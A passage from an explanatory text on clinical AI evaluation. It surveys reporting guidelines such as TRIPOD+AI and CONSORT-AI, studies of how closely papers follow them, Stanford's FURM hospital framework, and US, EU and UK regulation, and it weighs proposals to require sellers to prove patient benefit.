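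Evaluators have a practical reason to measure more than a model's performance. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) attributes failed deployments largely to disrupted workflows, manual data entry, fragmented data and lack of trust. It also says that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, but it cites only one article for this figure, which is too little support to use it for planning. Also, a pilot that ends early isn't always a failure, since the hospital may have learned that the product doesn't work there.

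Cabitza and Dragoni propose a dashboard with separate indicators instead of a single score. A single score could hide a disqualifying weakness, such as having nobody available at night to answer a sepsis model's alerts. A dashboard would show that gap, but the hospital would still have to decide which weaknesses rule a system out.

A more basic objection to scores, checklists and dashboards is that sensible questions alone don't make a validated measure. To validate one, researchers would have to rate systems before deployment and follow them for a year or more. If the ratings are valid, systems with better ones should stay in use longer, cause fewer incidents or improve more decisions. Different assessors should also give the same system similar ratings.

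Cabitza and Dragoni have not yet done this, but they plan to apply their framework to real deployments and use the results to refine the indicators. That is a reasonable way to develop a measure, but validating it would require new deployments, for the same reason that researchers shouldn't test a prediction model on the patients they used to build it.

An unvalidated checklist can still be useful to a hospital. Asking "who answers the alerts at night?" can expose a problem that would make the deployment fail, whether or not the answer predicts success in general. The risk is that a buyer or regulator will treat a completed checklist as evidence that the system will work. Any rating would also have to apply to a particular system at a particular site, because Epic's second version produced twice as many flagged visits per true case at Michigan as at Emory.

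## Reporting guidelines, evaluation frameworks and regulation

Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose in a paper, evaluation frameworks list what a hospital should test before it adopts a system, and regulations set out what a company or hospital must show by law. They are easy to confuse because all three can take the form of a checklist. A team testing Epic's first sepsis model could have followed a reporting guideline fully and still found that the model ranked patients poorly. A hospital working through an evaluation framework would have asked who had time to assess everyone the model flagged. As for regulation, Epic sold the model without FDA clearance.

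### What authors should report

Researchers have written a separate guideline for each stage of evidence, usually by adding AI items to an older checklist.

| Guideline | Type of study | Main points about AI |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Fairness, access to code, handling of poor inputs, expertise users need |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of a language model | Prompts, who judged the answers, human oversight |
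| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how researchers prepared them, fairness |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use by clinicians | How often users followed the advice, usability, errors |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocol for a randomised trial | Planned version, inputs and users |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Results of a randomised trial | Version used, how outputs entered decisions, analysis of errors |

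TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist, is the main reporting guideline that covers calibration and clinical utility. It requires authors to name every measure they used to assess performance, and gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. Its developers clearly expect all three, but a paper that used only AUROC can meet the literal requirement by naming it.

Diagnostic accuracy studies usually report a positive or negative result instead of a probability, so calibration matters less in STARD-AI. The guideline requires the full two-by-two table and a statement of whether the threshold was chosen in advance. Readers can use the table to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and then recalculate the positive predictive value for a clinic where the disease is rarer.

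DECIDE-AI covers human use in the most detail. Authors who follow it report how often users agreed with the system, when and why they did not follow its advice, and whether that advice changed their minds. The guideline is meant to produce results like the table of right and wrong answers from the dermatology experiment with CORA.

CONSORT-AI applies to trials with any outcome, so a trial that measured only how many polyps doctors found could comply fully without showing that the AI improved patients' health.

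The guidelines in the table contain little about explanations, but CLAIM, a separate checklist for medical imaging, includes an item on which explanation method researchers used, such as a heat map, and how they validated it.

### How closely papers follow the guidelines

Reporting seems to be most complete in trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 randomised trials of AI. The median trial reported 90% of the guideline's items, although only ten papers mentioned using it. Reports often left out the version of the algorithm tested, which is a serious gap because a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial.

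Reporting has been much worse in studies of prediction models. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) examined 152 papers against the original TRIPOD checklist. The median paper reported 39% of the applicable items.

In their review of 78 fetal ultrasound studies, Lundström-Imanov and Günalp measured adherence to three checklists at once:

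| Checklist | Median adherence | Middle half of studies |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | 71% | 60% to 82% |
| TRIPOD+AI | 64% | 52% to 74% |
| DECIDE-AI (16 studies) | 41% | 28% to 55% |

These percentages don't show how well authors follow the guidelines, because the review includes studies from as far back as 2015 and TRIPOD+AI came out in 2024. The figure for DECIDE-AI may also be low partly because the guideline didn't suit some of the studies. The reviewers applied it to 16 studies but found only six that had compared the AI prospectively in a clinic, which is roughly the kind of study it was written for.

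A study can also meet most of a guideline's items and still omit the most important one. Only 19 of the 78 studies (24%) reported calibration, even though the median study met almost two thirds of the TRIPOD+AI items. Among the studies that reported it, the median expected calibration error was 0.08 on the researchers' own test data and 0.17 when the scanner, the stage of pregnancy or the image quality differed. A hospital with another brand of scanner would therefore want to see calibration results, which most of the papers left out.

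Researchers disclosed much the same information whether or not a model was on the market. Of the twelve studies of products with US clearance or a European CE mark, four reported the calibration and related results that the product's intended use called for, and one fully described both the model and its data.

A study can be completely reported and still be badly biased, as when a team states openly that it tested a model on the patients it had used to build it. Reviewers can judge that bias with PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also use it to judge whether the study applies to the patients in question.

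Risk-of-bias ratings help a reviewer explain what is wrong with a study, but they may not help a hospital choose between products. Nearly every study in the neurosurgery review was rated at high risk of bias under the older PROBAST, and that rating doesn't distinguish a model with one missing analysis from one with worthless data.

### Frameworks for hospitals

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has one of the best documented frameworks. Its data science team assesses whether a proposed system is fair, useful and reliable, which gives the method its name, FURM. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Standing on FURM Ground*:

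1. Interview the people affected, and look for conflicts between their values and the way the system would work.
2. Simulate how much good the system would do, given its accuracy, the planned response to each output and the staff available.
3. Project the costs and savings to see whether the hospital could afford to keep it running.
4. Check whether the hospital's computer systems can support it, and design the deployment.
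5. Plan how to monitor it and measure its effects.

The simulation is the step most obviously missing from accuracy studies. Before a clinic has paid for anything, the simulation can show how much net benefit the clinic would lose to a staff shortage.

Stanford assessed six systems in this way, and two went on to planning and implementation. This suggests that the assessments affected decisions, but hospital projects also stall for lack of money or interest, so the other four may have stopped for reasons unrelated to FURM. The count also doesn't show whether the two systems that advanced helped patients.

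*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Stanford audit of two models that identify patients who may want to discuss care near the end of life. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Among general hospital patients, Epic's model flagged 20% of those who doctors thought might die, compared with 69% for Stanford's own model. These figures measure agreement with doctors, because the audit did not check the models against actual deaths.

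Lu and colleagues then presented the results to ten clinicians. All ten said that overall and subgroup performance would affect whether they used the models, and nine said the same of calibration.

Other frameworks come from reading the literature instead of assessing products. Jacob (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, reviewed 44 studies and sorted their criteria into seven groups:

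- integration with other systems and with the workflow
- monitoring, governance and accountability
- performance and quality
- acceptability, trust and training
- costs
- technological safety and transparency
- scalability and impact

The groups contain 28 narrower criteria. Only one group covers performance in the usual sense, so the list is useful for finding what a committee has missed if it has so far looked only at AUROC.

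The framework is weaker as a measuring instrument. The search mostly covered papers with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, so it could have missed work that used the term "machine learning". It also excluded evaluations of individual tools, so the 28 criteria reflect what authors think evaluators should look at, not what has distinguished successful tools from failed ones. Jacob planned to put the framework to a panel of experts and test it in real health care settings later.

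Jacob also points out that many assessors lack the training to use such frameworks. Stanford has a data science team, but a small rural hospital may have nobody who can run a simulation or check a calibration plot.

### US rules on devices and decision support

The FDA's requirements depend on a product's route to market. Companies seeking premarket approval for a high-risk device must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require proof that patients benefit.

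Some decision support software is not reviewed at all because a law passed in 2016 excludes it from the definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must also work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

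The FDA published a new interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the agency was adding conditions not in the law. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* reports that more products can now be sold without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

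The condition about independent review makes interpretability a legal question. A company can avoid FDA review partly by designing software whose reasons a clinician can check, but it doesn't have to show that clinicians check them successfully. The experiments with CORA's cited answers and with heat maps on chest X-rays suggest that the law's safeguard, the chance to review a recommendation, is weak.

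The day after publishing the new guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The withdrawn guidance described how to show that a program's output is linked to the condition, that the program calculates the output correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. It was never binding, so the legal standard hasn't changed, but companies have lost a description of good evidence.

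The FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan" for changes after clearance. In the plan, the company describes how it will modify the model and test each modification. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

Manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This works well when a part breaks but poorly when a model misses a diagnosis. If a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, for example, staff may never suspect the software.

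### Labels for AI in health records

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records. Its *HTI-1 Final Rule* introduced the first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified records. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, how its developers validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, or "model cards", to nutrition labels.

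ONC's new rule, HTI-5, abolishes the model cards and a duty on developers to manage the tools' risks. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements apply until then. Although ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria rather than the 34 it had proposed, it still dropped the model cards.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule. The saving estimated in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) is for the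 whole rule, not only the cards.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This is a good reply to the claim that clinicians rarely looked at the cards. A buyer needs to read a card once before signing a contract, so how often clinicians open it is a poor measure of its value.

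The lost requirement offered limited protection, because a company could meet it by disclosing poor results, and it did not require anyone to show a benefit. But many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the rule against discrimination still applies to them. A tool that doesn't help patients can comply with that rule if it is equally unhelpful to all of them.

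Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier for its entire record system has much less bargaining power.

Records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot, show what a government can learn by checking AI systems in use. Six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approved share rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Those reversals aren't all mistakes if the software is designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. Nobody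 could have calculated the difference without records of both decisions, and the public learned of it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to requiring proof of benefit. Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by an independent body before sale, and its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

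However, the regulation defines clinical benefit broadly enough to include outcomes related to diagnosis. A company whose software reads mammograms can therefore argue that finding cancers accurately is itself the benefit. EU guidance on software describes much the same three kinds of evidence as the document the FDA withdrew. None of the three has to come from a trial that follows patients to see whether they live longer or recover sooner.

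The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties concern performance and safety, so a provider could meet all of them without showing that its system improves patient care.

Those duties have not begun. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and it postponed them:

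| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes both changes. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that legislators wanted technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove its accuracy is "suitable" when nobody has agreed how to measure it.

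Medical devices might never come fully under these duties. The European Commission's health department has separately proposed removing them from the high-risk rules, though the Commission could later put them back. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the Omnibus became law, described that proposal as still under negotiation.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical AI under device regulations from 2002, which require evidence of safety and performance. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor products more closely after sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a programme called AI Airlock, in which companies test products that are hard to regulate under its supervision, so that it can learn what rules those products need. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise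 on a new framework for AI in health care.

Questions of benefit mostly arise later, when the National Health Service (NHS) decides what to use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, can recommend a promising technology for a limited period while researchers gather more evidence, or decline to recommend it. In 2023, NICE concluded that software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before routine NHS use, although such products were already legally on sale.

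### Should sellers have to prove more?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require evidence in three phases. Before clearance, a company would test its device on stored data from varied patients and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in real clinics, measuring safety and usability. After clearance, it would have to run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

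The order is sensible, but the sample sizes are too small. If none of 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A trial of 2,000 people, half of them with the device, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 20% to about 15%. If complications affected only 2% of patients, the device would have to cut them to about 0.6% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the fall. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the minimum of 500 by pointing out that most existing trials are smaller, but that doesn't show that 500 is enough.

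Delay is a strong argument against heavier requirements. If clinics had been barred from using the Swedish breast screening software until the trial reported its main result, women would have waited almost five years for any benefit, and radiologists would have kept doing readings that the software could spare them.

Delay also makes evidence outdated, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. A change control plan can help if the trial tests the whole process of using a system and the company then shows that each update is at least as accurate. This is less convincing for a language model, because clinicians may respond differently to a new version.

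The cost of trials could favour large companies. Start-ups depend on short rounds of funding, and according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors value FDA clearance far more than evidence of clinical benefit. A start-up that spent three years on a trial might run out of money while a rival was already selling its device. And when insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes, a company with better evidence earns nothing extra.

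One reason to require the evidence from every seller is that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for producing it. Public grants or shared trials could help small companies, and insurers could pay more for products with proven benefits.

Light requirements also create work for hospitals. If 500 hospitals each repeated Stanford's 115-hour audit of the same two models, it would take 57,500 hours, or about 32 working years. Some of that work has to be local, as the differing results of Epic's model show, but the developer's basic claims don't need to be checked at every hospital, and one good independent study could replace much of the duplication.

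Patients abroad may also be harmed. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that countries without the means to assess AI often rely on US clearance. They want the World Health Organization to require local testing before such AI devices spread. The Kenyan trial shows that rigorous local testing is possible, though it needed a well-organised clinic network and outside researchers.

One compromise is clearance that expires. A company could sell its product for two years, for example, and would then need results from real use to continue. Germany does something similar for health apps. Statutory insurers can pay for an app provisionally, usually for a year, while its maker collects evidence that it improves care. An app that isn't shown to improve care loses its place on the list of covered apps.

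An expiry date on approval would be hard to enforce. US drug companies have often been late with the trials they promised in return for accelerated approval. Software is also hard to withdraw once staff depend on it, as they did on Epic's sepsis alerts. An expiry date would be more credible if the company had to enrol its first hospitals in a randomised comparison from the start, as Penda did with AI Consult.

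Another compromise is to require more evidence for devices whose mistakes would do more harm. US and EU device law already do this to some extent. Abulibdeh and colleagues, however, partly abandon the idea in their conclusion, where they ask for registered prospective trials before clearance for every AI device in the FDA's middle and highest risk classes. That requirement would cover scanners whose AI only sharpens images.

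To match evidence requirements to risk, regulators need to know what a product is for, and they mostly rely on the seller's stated purpose. But a language model sold for summarising records can also suggest a diagnosis if a doctor asks for one. A company therefore has a reason to state a low-risk purpose and leave users to discover the riskier uses. Regulators could require sellers to sample how clinicians use the product and to produce stronger evidence if a riskier use is common.
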